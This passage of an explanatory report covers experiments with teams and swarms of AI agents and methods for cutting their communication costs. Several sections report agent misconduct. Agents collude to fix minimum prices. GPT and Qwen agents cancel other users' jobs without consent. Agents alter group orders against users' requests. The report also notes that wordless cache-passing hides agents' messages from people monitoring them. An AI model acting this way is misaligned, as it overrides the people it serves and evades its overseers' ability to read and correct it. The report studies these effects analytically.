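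Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 finds in common, but those 12 were more than half of the 21 flaws the independent agents found. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and added nine flaws to the swarm's total. The swarm was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate when it stopped, so it would probably have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens.

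These figures count "tokens sampled", which normally means the tokens a model writes, so they would exclude the tokens the 45 agents read on the forum. If each agent wrote ten posts of 200 tokens and read everyone else's once, this reading would add about four million input tokens. Each time the agents reread their histories would add more.

### Swarms that built a game

In the flaw search, an agent that misses something doesn't spoil anyone else's work. To test agents on work whose parts depend on one another, Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the shared version.

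Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm merged and how much code the agents shared. If an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in a file, its code sharing for that file is 20%, because other agents wrote the other 20. Anthropic averaged this over the agent's files, giving more weight to the files the agent mostly wrote itself, and reported the result for the median agent. A score of zero means the agent worked only on files that no other agent worked on.

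The two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents 980, about 11 and 12 per agent, and closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but each agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code. Anthropic sees the separate files as a way of avoiding the problem by "hardly working together at all". That seems harsh, since dividing a program by file is sensible if the pieces fit together. The merge rate and the amount of shared code don't show whether they did.

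The games were bad with every model. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn, so there is no evidence that Sonnet 5's way of working led to a better product. Anthropic doesn't report an attempt by one agent working alone or the number of tokens the swarms used, so the experiment also doesn't show whether adding agents was worthwhile.

Telling the agents how to organize themselves made little difference. One version of the prompt only asked them to form teams and work together. Another listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. At Cursor, by contrast, dividing agents into planners and workers had got a stalled project moving again. This may be because Cursor built the roles into the program that ran its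 agents, whereas Anthropic only described them in a prompt.

### Identical agents make identical choices

Agents with the same model and the same prompt also tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 created a branch, or separate line of changes, named "mvp-game-loop". In another swarm, Anthropic asked each agent to create something impressive. More than half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could message each other but didn't use this to spread out over different projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

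A standard formula shows how much similarity can reduce the value of numbers. Suppose n agents each estimate something and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.3, 45 agents are worth 3.2 independent ones and 10,000 agents are worth 3.3. Anthropic didn't measure ρ, and the formula is too pessimistic for a search, where one agent with an unusual idea can be enough. But it does explain why a vote among many copies of one model may add little.

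Similarity does more harm when agents compete for a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a similar effect in a traffic game. Fifty agents running on a GPT model chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When one added sentence warned them that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the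 same way but didn't get stuck on one road. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided.

Similar agents can also coordinate without messages, though this doesn't always benefit others. In a pricing game, three to eight Anthropic agents selling the same product agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

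Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help agents agree on rules for shared resources, but the ray tracers show that being able to talk isn't enough. The company expects agents in ordinary use to differ more than these agents did, since they will have different histories and run on models from different companies.

### Facts spread across four agents

The experiments described so far gave every agent the same information. In a hidden-profile test, each member of a group knows something the others don't, and the group can choose correctly only by combining what they know. Psychologists devised these tests for people, and *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) cites a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus on how human groups pool unshared information.

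Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates. All four know the same three points in favor of Ana. Ben has four equally strong points in his favor, but each agent knows only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore starts with three reasons to choose Ana and one to choose Ben. If all four mention their private point, the group sees that Ben leads four to three. But if the discussion begins with everyone agreeing about Ana, an agent may decide its point about Ben no longer matters.

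Anthropic's groups of four agents made choices of this kind about hiring, investments and property. The agents voted after a discussion, and a group succeeded if most of its votes went to the better option. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time over 400 trials, while groups running on other Claude models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

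Most models' groups scored about as well as chance, or worse. A majority of four votes takes at least three, so four agents voting at random between two options would reach a majority for the better one in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The models could weigh the facts, since they did so when working alone, but the groups failed to bring out the facts or to act on them.

Messages are necessary here too. The test makes the wrong option look better to each agent, so a group that didn't communicate would almost always choose wrongly. The messages therefore account for most of the Mythos 5 groups' success. But a program that copied all four agents' facts into one context would do better still, without any discussion. Discussion makes more sense when the material is too long or too private to copy.

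Telling agents to take lone reports seriously could also lead them to believe false ones. In another test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could have identified the liar from contradictions. When the scout was set to lie more often, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Readily believing a lone colleague helps an agent on hidden profiles but hurts it when a colleague lies. Mythos 5, the stronger model, did best on both tests, so it was better at judging whom to believe rather than simply more trusting.

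### A separate agent for every user

The agents in Anthropic's hidden-profile groups had different information but the same goal. When people each have their own agent working on a shared calendar or budget, the agents' instructions differ too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with one agent that served all the users. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. Researchers' agents share a token budget for overnight computing jobs, programmers' agents try to get their changes merged before a release, patients' agents book urgent appointments at a full clinic, and personal assistants place a group food order or book a trip.

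The table shows results for teams whose agents could message each other.

| Setting | Score | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
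| Group orders and trips | Orders that honor one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In one of the budget scenarios, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If nobody cancels anything, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, but every job needs 15 hours, so none finishes. A better plan would be to run all 40 of Nadia's jobs, which provide evidence for an important launch decision, and five of Viktor's ten, using 99 million tokens. Omar and Rosa have both said that their jobs can be cut or postponed, but each told only their own agent.

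Teams whose agents couldn't communicate achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, so messages helped here. They helped less in larger teams, where many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or paused other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per trial, although trials where this happened usually had higher total value.

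Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the budget teams at every size, and teams whose lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight users. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team structure, because the researchers told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good and told the single agent only to do its best for everyone. The single agent might also have done better with the lead's instructions.

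Clear instructions also explain much of the result at the clinic. Agents there often offered an urgent patient a later appointment or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine booking. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the team to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent scored 84.3% without those instructions.

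Messaging did not generally improve results at the clinic. On the trials that both kinds of team ran, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and messaging teams 69.5%. Even the silent agents could read the shared patient notes and calendar. The messaging Opus 5 team failed some patients whose facts had arrived in several calls. For 80% of these patients, an agent had all the information needed by the end, so missing information was not usually what prevented the booking.

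### Why reading messages first helped

Timing was a larger problem with group orders. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner with a limit of $92, and the order that follows their notes comes to $91.90, so one careless addition can push out something a colleague asked for. The agents work simultaneously, and each receives messages only when its current turn ends, so an agent filling the cart can place the order before it receives a message about the order.

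Across four models, the ordering agent had been sent the special request in 94% to 99% of the trials that ended in an order, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The order honored the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had it in context, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't.

The researchers reran failed trials with a check that blocked the order until the ordering agent had read its messages. With the check, 73.1% of the Opus 5 reruns and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 reruns succeeded. When the researchers reran the same trials without it, 45.5% and 30.3% succeeded, so the check itself accounts for about 28 percentage points with Opus 5 and 32 with Sonnet 5.

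A plain rerun may succeed through lucky timing, but the ordering agent can still order before it reads the request, which the check prevents. Letting only a lead place the order worked no better than a plain rerun, presumably because a lead can also order too soon. The check did not solve everything, since agents that had read the request still ignored it in about a third or more of their orders.

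Adding rules such as "don't change another user's items without asking" to the agents' instructions raised success on new trials from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. Both rates were still well below the single agent's. Agents still changed orders against a user's request in more than half of the trials, so the rules still needed to be enforced by software.

Serving users separately also took more tokens. One run of 74 of the scenarios with a messaging Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Running all the setups once takes 5.4 billion, so the single agent used at most 2 billion. People may still want their own agents for privacy, or because their interests conflict. The study scored the result for the group, which most of the agents had no instruction to maximize.

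### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger group of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The agents proved that it need not, because its speed can grow without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

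According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people at the company divided the work at the highest level. They put agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave separate groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI also encouraged groups to try different approaches.

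OpenAI changed the arrangement as results came in. At first, its agents worked on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that found the proof. That group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

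OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes work. If 10,000 agents ran throughout and produced all of it, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages on average, or about three messages an hour. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the writing was work between messages. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. Even if every message had passed between a different pair, about 95% of the pairs would never have exchanged one.

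At GPT-6 Astra's September price of $50 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. The agents ran on a stronger internal model with no public price, but OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave a similar estimate, several million dollars, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. One agent writing at the same pace would have needed about 100 years to produce as much text.

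Nobody knows whether the proof needed that much text. OpenAI didn't report an attempt by one agent or a smaller group with the same model, and it switched to a more fully trained version of the model partway through. The success could have come more from the model, the Euler solution or the ideas passed between groups than from the number of agents. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents and the mathematicians working on related problems both relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Credit is in dispute because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work.

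OpenAI also didn't report how the agents within a group divided the work, how many agents read each message or how many input tokens they used. If a message averaged 200 tokens and all 10,000 agents had read every one, they would have read 5.4 trillion tokens, more than 40 times as many as they wrote. A group of that size almost certainly needs some way to decide which messages each agent reads, and OpenAI hasn't described the one it used.

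## Shorter, fewer and non-verbal messages

How much a team reads depends largely on who may message whom. If all five agents in a team message one another, each sends four messages per round, making 20 in total. If one of the five is an orchestrator, it sends four assignments and receives four reports, making 8. At 200 tokens per message, the agents read 4,000 tokens per round in the first team and 1,600 in the second.

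Researchers have tried to reduce how much agents read by removing links between them, blocking repetition, training them to be brief, and replacing words with a model's internal states. They have mostly tested these methods on short questions, where messages make up much of what the agents read.

### Removing links

In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) first removed links between agents at random. Four GPT-3.5 agents answering multiple-choice questions did up to 2.83% better with 10% to 30% of their links removed.

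AgentPrune learns which links between agents to remove. It gives every link a weight, both for messages within a round and for what agents pass on to the next round. It then samples several versions of the team, in which links with higher weights are more likely to appear, lets each version answer, and raises the weights of the links in the versions that did well. The training objective also favors simple patterns of links. After a short trial, AgentPrune keeps only the links with the highest weights. For a large set of questions, it learns from five or ten and uses the same links for the rest.

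Zhang and colleagues added AgentPrune to two existing systems, GPTSwarm and AutoGen, with five GPT-4 agents each. They report 28.1% to 72.8% fewer input tokens, while scores changed by between −0.9 and +2.8 points. Cost fell by less than input did. On short programming problems, GPTSwarm's input fell by 72.8% and its cost by 48%, because the agents still had to write their answers. On the same problems, AutoGen's input fell by 36% and its cost by 17%, partly because its agents wrote 7% more than before.

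Removing links can also limit the damage a bad agent does. When the researchers tampered with agents' role instructions, a fully connected team's score fell from 83.1% to 78.4%, while the score of a team using AgentPrune fell from 84.7% to 83.9%.

AgentPrune needs more than three agents and some links that can be removed. A team with an orchestrator has few such links, because a worker that loses its link to the orchestrator can't receive a task or report back.

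### Passing on only new information

In an ordinary debate, every agent reads every other agent's answer, even when the answers are the same. *S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents count the laundry in a hotel. Two get 1,200 pieces and one gets 720. In the next round of an ordinary debate, the agents would read six answers in total, two each.

S²-MAD uses a simple program to extract each agent's final answer. Before an agent reads the others' messages, the program discards any whose answer matches the agent's own or one it has already received. The two agents that answered 1,200 would each read only the 720 answer, and the third would read the 1,200 answer once, so three of the six messages remain. An agent that receives nothing new stays silent. The agents debate in small groups that exchange summaries, and a majority vote settles any disagreement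 left at the end.

The table shows accuracy and tokens per question with GPT-4. Both kinds of debate had five agents and up to four rounds.

| Test | One agent | Vote among 40 answers | Ordinary debate | S²-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.8%, 380 | 94.3%, 15,200 | 93.3%, 50,400 | 94.2%, 2,780 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.0%, 710 | 81.0%, 27,900 | 78.7%, 70,900 | 77.3%, 11,200 |
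| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 83.7%, 390 | 88.4%, 15,400 | 90.8%, 61,700 | 88.1%, 4,710 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 47.2%, 2,230 | 53.0%, 90,000 | 59.7%, 109,600 | 60.8%, 27,100 |

S²-MAD saves the most tokens, 94.5%, on GSM8K, where a single agent is already right 92.8% of the time. Agents send nothing when they agree, so the saving is largest where debate is least needed. S²-MAD still uses seven times as many tokens as one agent there, for a gain of 1.4 points. One agent could use those tokens to answer seven times and take a vote, but the main results include only a vote among 40 answers. S²-MAD has a clearer advantage on GPQA, where it beats the 40-answer vote by almost eight points with less than a third of the tokens.

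Zeng and colleagues report an accuracy loss of under 2%, but on MMLU the loss is 2.7 points. Repetition may also be useful. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, turning off the filter raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.6%, although it nearly tripled token use. An answer that three agents reached separately deserves more trust than an answer from one, and the filter hides how many agents reached it.

### Training agents to write briefly

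Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained pairs of agents to need fewer words. The model, Llama 3 8B, produces several conversations for each task, and each conversation τ gets the reward

R(τ) = R_task(τ) − λ_token · R_token(τ) + λ_loss / R_loss(τ).

R_task scores the answer. R_token is the length of the conversation divided by that of the longest attempt at the same task. R_loss is larger when the text is less probable under the original model, so the last term rewards ordinary, readable language and discourages private codes. The two λs set the balance between the terms. The researchers then train the model on the best conversations, or on pairs of better and worse continuations, and repeat the process with the improved model.

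In one test of OPTIMA, each of the two agents received only some of the facts needed for each question. An untrained debating pair used 544 tokens and scored 25.9%, while a trained pair used 55 tokens and scored 74.2%. On competition mathematics, the most concise version of OPTIMA used 82% fewer tokens than the debating pair, with about the same accuracy. On school mathematics, it saved about half. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (Kar and Kumar, 2025) credits OPTIMA with a saving of up to 88.5% on mathematics, which is more than OPTIMA's main results show against debate.

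Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from practice, since the pair was trained on similar tasks and the agents it was compared with were not. The method also requires a model whose weights the developer can change, and Chen and colleagues tested it without tools.

### Passing internal states instead of words

For each token it reads, a language model stores two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, in every layer of the network so that it can refer back to the token later. Providers save this key-value cache when they offer a discount for cached input. Agents that communicate in text turn their internal states into words, and the next agent has to compute new states from those words.

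*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents pass each other their caches instead of text. One version has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. The planner reads the question, then feeds the output of its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. A fixed matrix first converts that output into the form the model expects. After up to 80 such steps, the program places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer. The critic and refiner do the same, and only the solver writes text.

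LatentMAS wrote 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens than teams that communicate in text, because three of its four agents write nothing. It also ran 4 to 4.3 times faster. On easy science questions with the small model Qwen3-4B, a text team wrote 2,420 tokens and got 96.4% right, a single agent wrote 724 and got 95.4% right, and LatentMAS wrote 581 and got 98.6% right. The count for LatentMAS leaves out its wordless steps, which also take computation. If the first three agents each took 80 of these steps, the total would be 821, slightly more than the single agent's but about a third of the text team's.

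Passing on the whole cache also avoids the loss that Tran and Kiela's inequality describes, because no agent has to summarize. But it doesn't keep contexts short. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) explains that the cache grows with every agent it passes through. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each, the cache for a context of 100,000 tokens takes up nearly 15 gigabytes. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists the amount of data to transfer as the method's main limitation.

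The agents have to be copies of the same model, because a different model couldn't use the cache. Cache-to-Cache, a related method, connects different models but requires training an additional network to merge their caches. The developer also needs direct access to the cache, and customers of Claude or GPT models receive only text, so Zou and colleagues used open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

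When agents exchange non-verbal messages, people can't read what they told one another. Cemri and colleagues could trace failures to particular agents because the logs were in words. With LatentMAS, a person sees only the solver's text and can't easily tell which agent introduced a mistake. Monitoring for misconduct also becomes harder. When Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, the researchers could read the agreement because it was in words.

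### Why the savings shrink on long tasks

The tests of these four methods used short questions or small programs. Suppose five agents each read a 200-token question and four 200-token messages per round. Messages make up 80% of the input, so cutting them from 20 per round to 8 reduces the input by 48%.

Now suppose each agent takes 25 steps, with a 5,000-token starting prompt and 1,000 tokens added per step. By the token formula from the opening example, the five agents read 2.125 million tokens of instructions and their own history. If they also exchange messages after every fifth step, each message stays in its reader's context and is read again at every later step. Messages from the first round are read 20 times, those from the second 15 times, and so on, for 50 readings over four rounds. With 20 messages per round, that adds 200,000 tokens, or 9% of the total. Cutting the messages to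 8 per round saves 120,000 tokens, about 5%.

Most of what the agents read in this example comes from the work itself, such as search results, files and error messages. Shortening these should save more than shortening the agents' messages.

### Trimming tool results and rationing advice

In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a supervising model, SupervisorAgent, to a team of agents and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. To save tokens, an ordinary program monitors the team as it works and calls the supervisor only when it detects an error, repetitive behavior such as paging down again and again, or a very long tool result. The supervisor can let the agent continue, add a hint, replace the tool result with a shorter or corrected version, or have another agent check a fact.

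With GPT-4.1, a team called Smolagent used an average of 528,000 tokens per question without the supervisor and 371,000 with it, a reduction of 29.7%. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own tokens, about 15% of the total. The team answered 50.9% of the questions correctly in both cases, but with the supervisor each question took up to a minute and a half longer on average.

Nearly half of the saving disappeared when the researchers stopped the supervisor from shortening tool results. A single agent could benefit from the same trimming, since it also leaves most of its tool results unused. But trimming can remove useful information. Lin and colleagues found that page structure and signs that a page had been cut off helped agents decide what to do next.

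The supervised team still used three times as many tokens as a single agent, which used 120,000 tokens and answered 40.0% of the questions correctly. Another team, AWorld, answered 60.0% correctly with 128,000 tokens and no supervisor, so a better basic design can matter more than supervision.

*M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), tested on multi-step tasks, limits how often one agent advises another. One agent lists milestones, another adds practical details, and a third acts. A fourth gives a hint only when the acting agent gets stuck or tries something impossible. PCE's rule for household robots also limits when agents speak, but it relies on a model's estimates, whereas M-Plan relies on feedback from the environment. The table shows success rates and average tokens per task with Qwen3-32B. HiPlan gives a hint at every step, and the other two systems reuse lessons from earlier tasks.

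| System | Household chores (ALFWorld) | Formal planning puzzles (PDDL) |
|---|---|---|
| M-Plan | 99.3%, 30,000 | 52.8%, 170,000 |
| HiPlan | 94.3%, 90,000 | 22.2%, 210,000 |
| G-Memory | 85.0%, 50,000 | 25.6%, 120,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 69.4%, 40,000 | 23.9%, 70,000 |

M-Plan used about two-thirds fewer tokens than HiPlan on the chores but only about a fifth fewer on the puzzles. The systems also differ in their memory and planning, so less frequent hints explain only part of the saving. The hints were useful, because M-Plan's success on the puzzles fell to 41.1% without them. M-Plan used more tokens on the puzzles than either memory system, and the main results don't include a plain single agent for comparison.

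### When a short message starts an expensive turn

The calculation for long tasks was based on agents reading their messages at the next step they would have taken anyway. If a message instead wakes an idle agent, that agent has to reread its whole context to respond. With a context of 500,000 tokens, this costs $0.10 at Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached input, or $5.00 if the cache has expired. Shortening the message from 200 tokens to 50 would save the sender less than a cent, so sending fewer messages saves far more than shortening them.

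SoluTerminal makes an app for running many coding agents side by side and uses it for its own work. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that from November 1 to 8, 57% of the company's spending on Claude, measured in weighted tokens, went on turns started by another agent's message. Those turns had a median context of about 500,000 tokens. Turns started by people accounted for about 20% of the spending. The agents had few rules about when to talk and sent about 7,800 messages in the eight days, some of which only repeated earlier ones.

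Some of the 57% is useful, because a message from a lead assigning a task also starts the turn in which the worker does it. But waiting for replies seems to have slowed the work. In the week from November 4, the agents merged about 12 changes a day, down from 33, and the median time from first commit to merge rose from 1.1 hours to 13.6, although the automatic checks still took 11 minutes. An internal review attributed the slowdown to agents waiting for another agent's permission and to a main branch that was frozen for about 37% of the time. A disk problem and a day of filming also disrupted work that week.

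SoluTerminal has since replaced some of these requests with a lock. Before, an agent that needed shared machine capacity, for instance to run heavy tests, had to ask another agent for permission. The request started a turn for the second agent, and the reply started another for the first. With a lock, ordinary software can grant the capacity or make the agent wait, so a second model doesn't have to read the request. Unlike the lock that slowed Cursor's early team, this one delays only agents that need the shared capacity. SoluTerminal introduced the lock on November 11 and considered it too early to measure the effect when it published its account nine days later.
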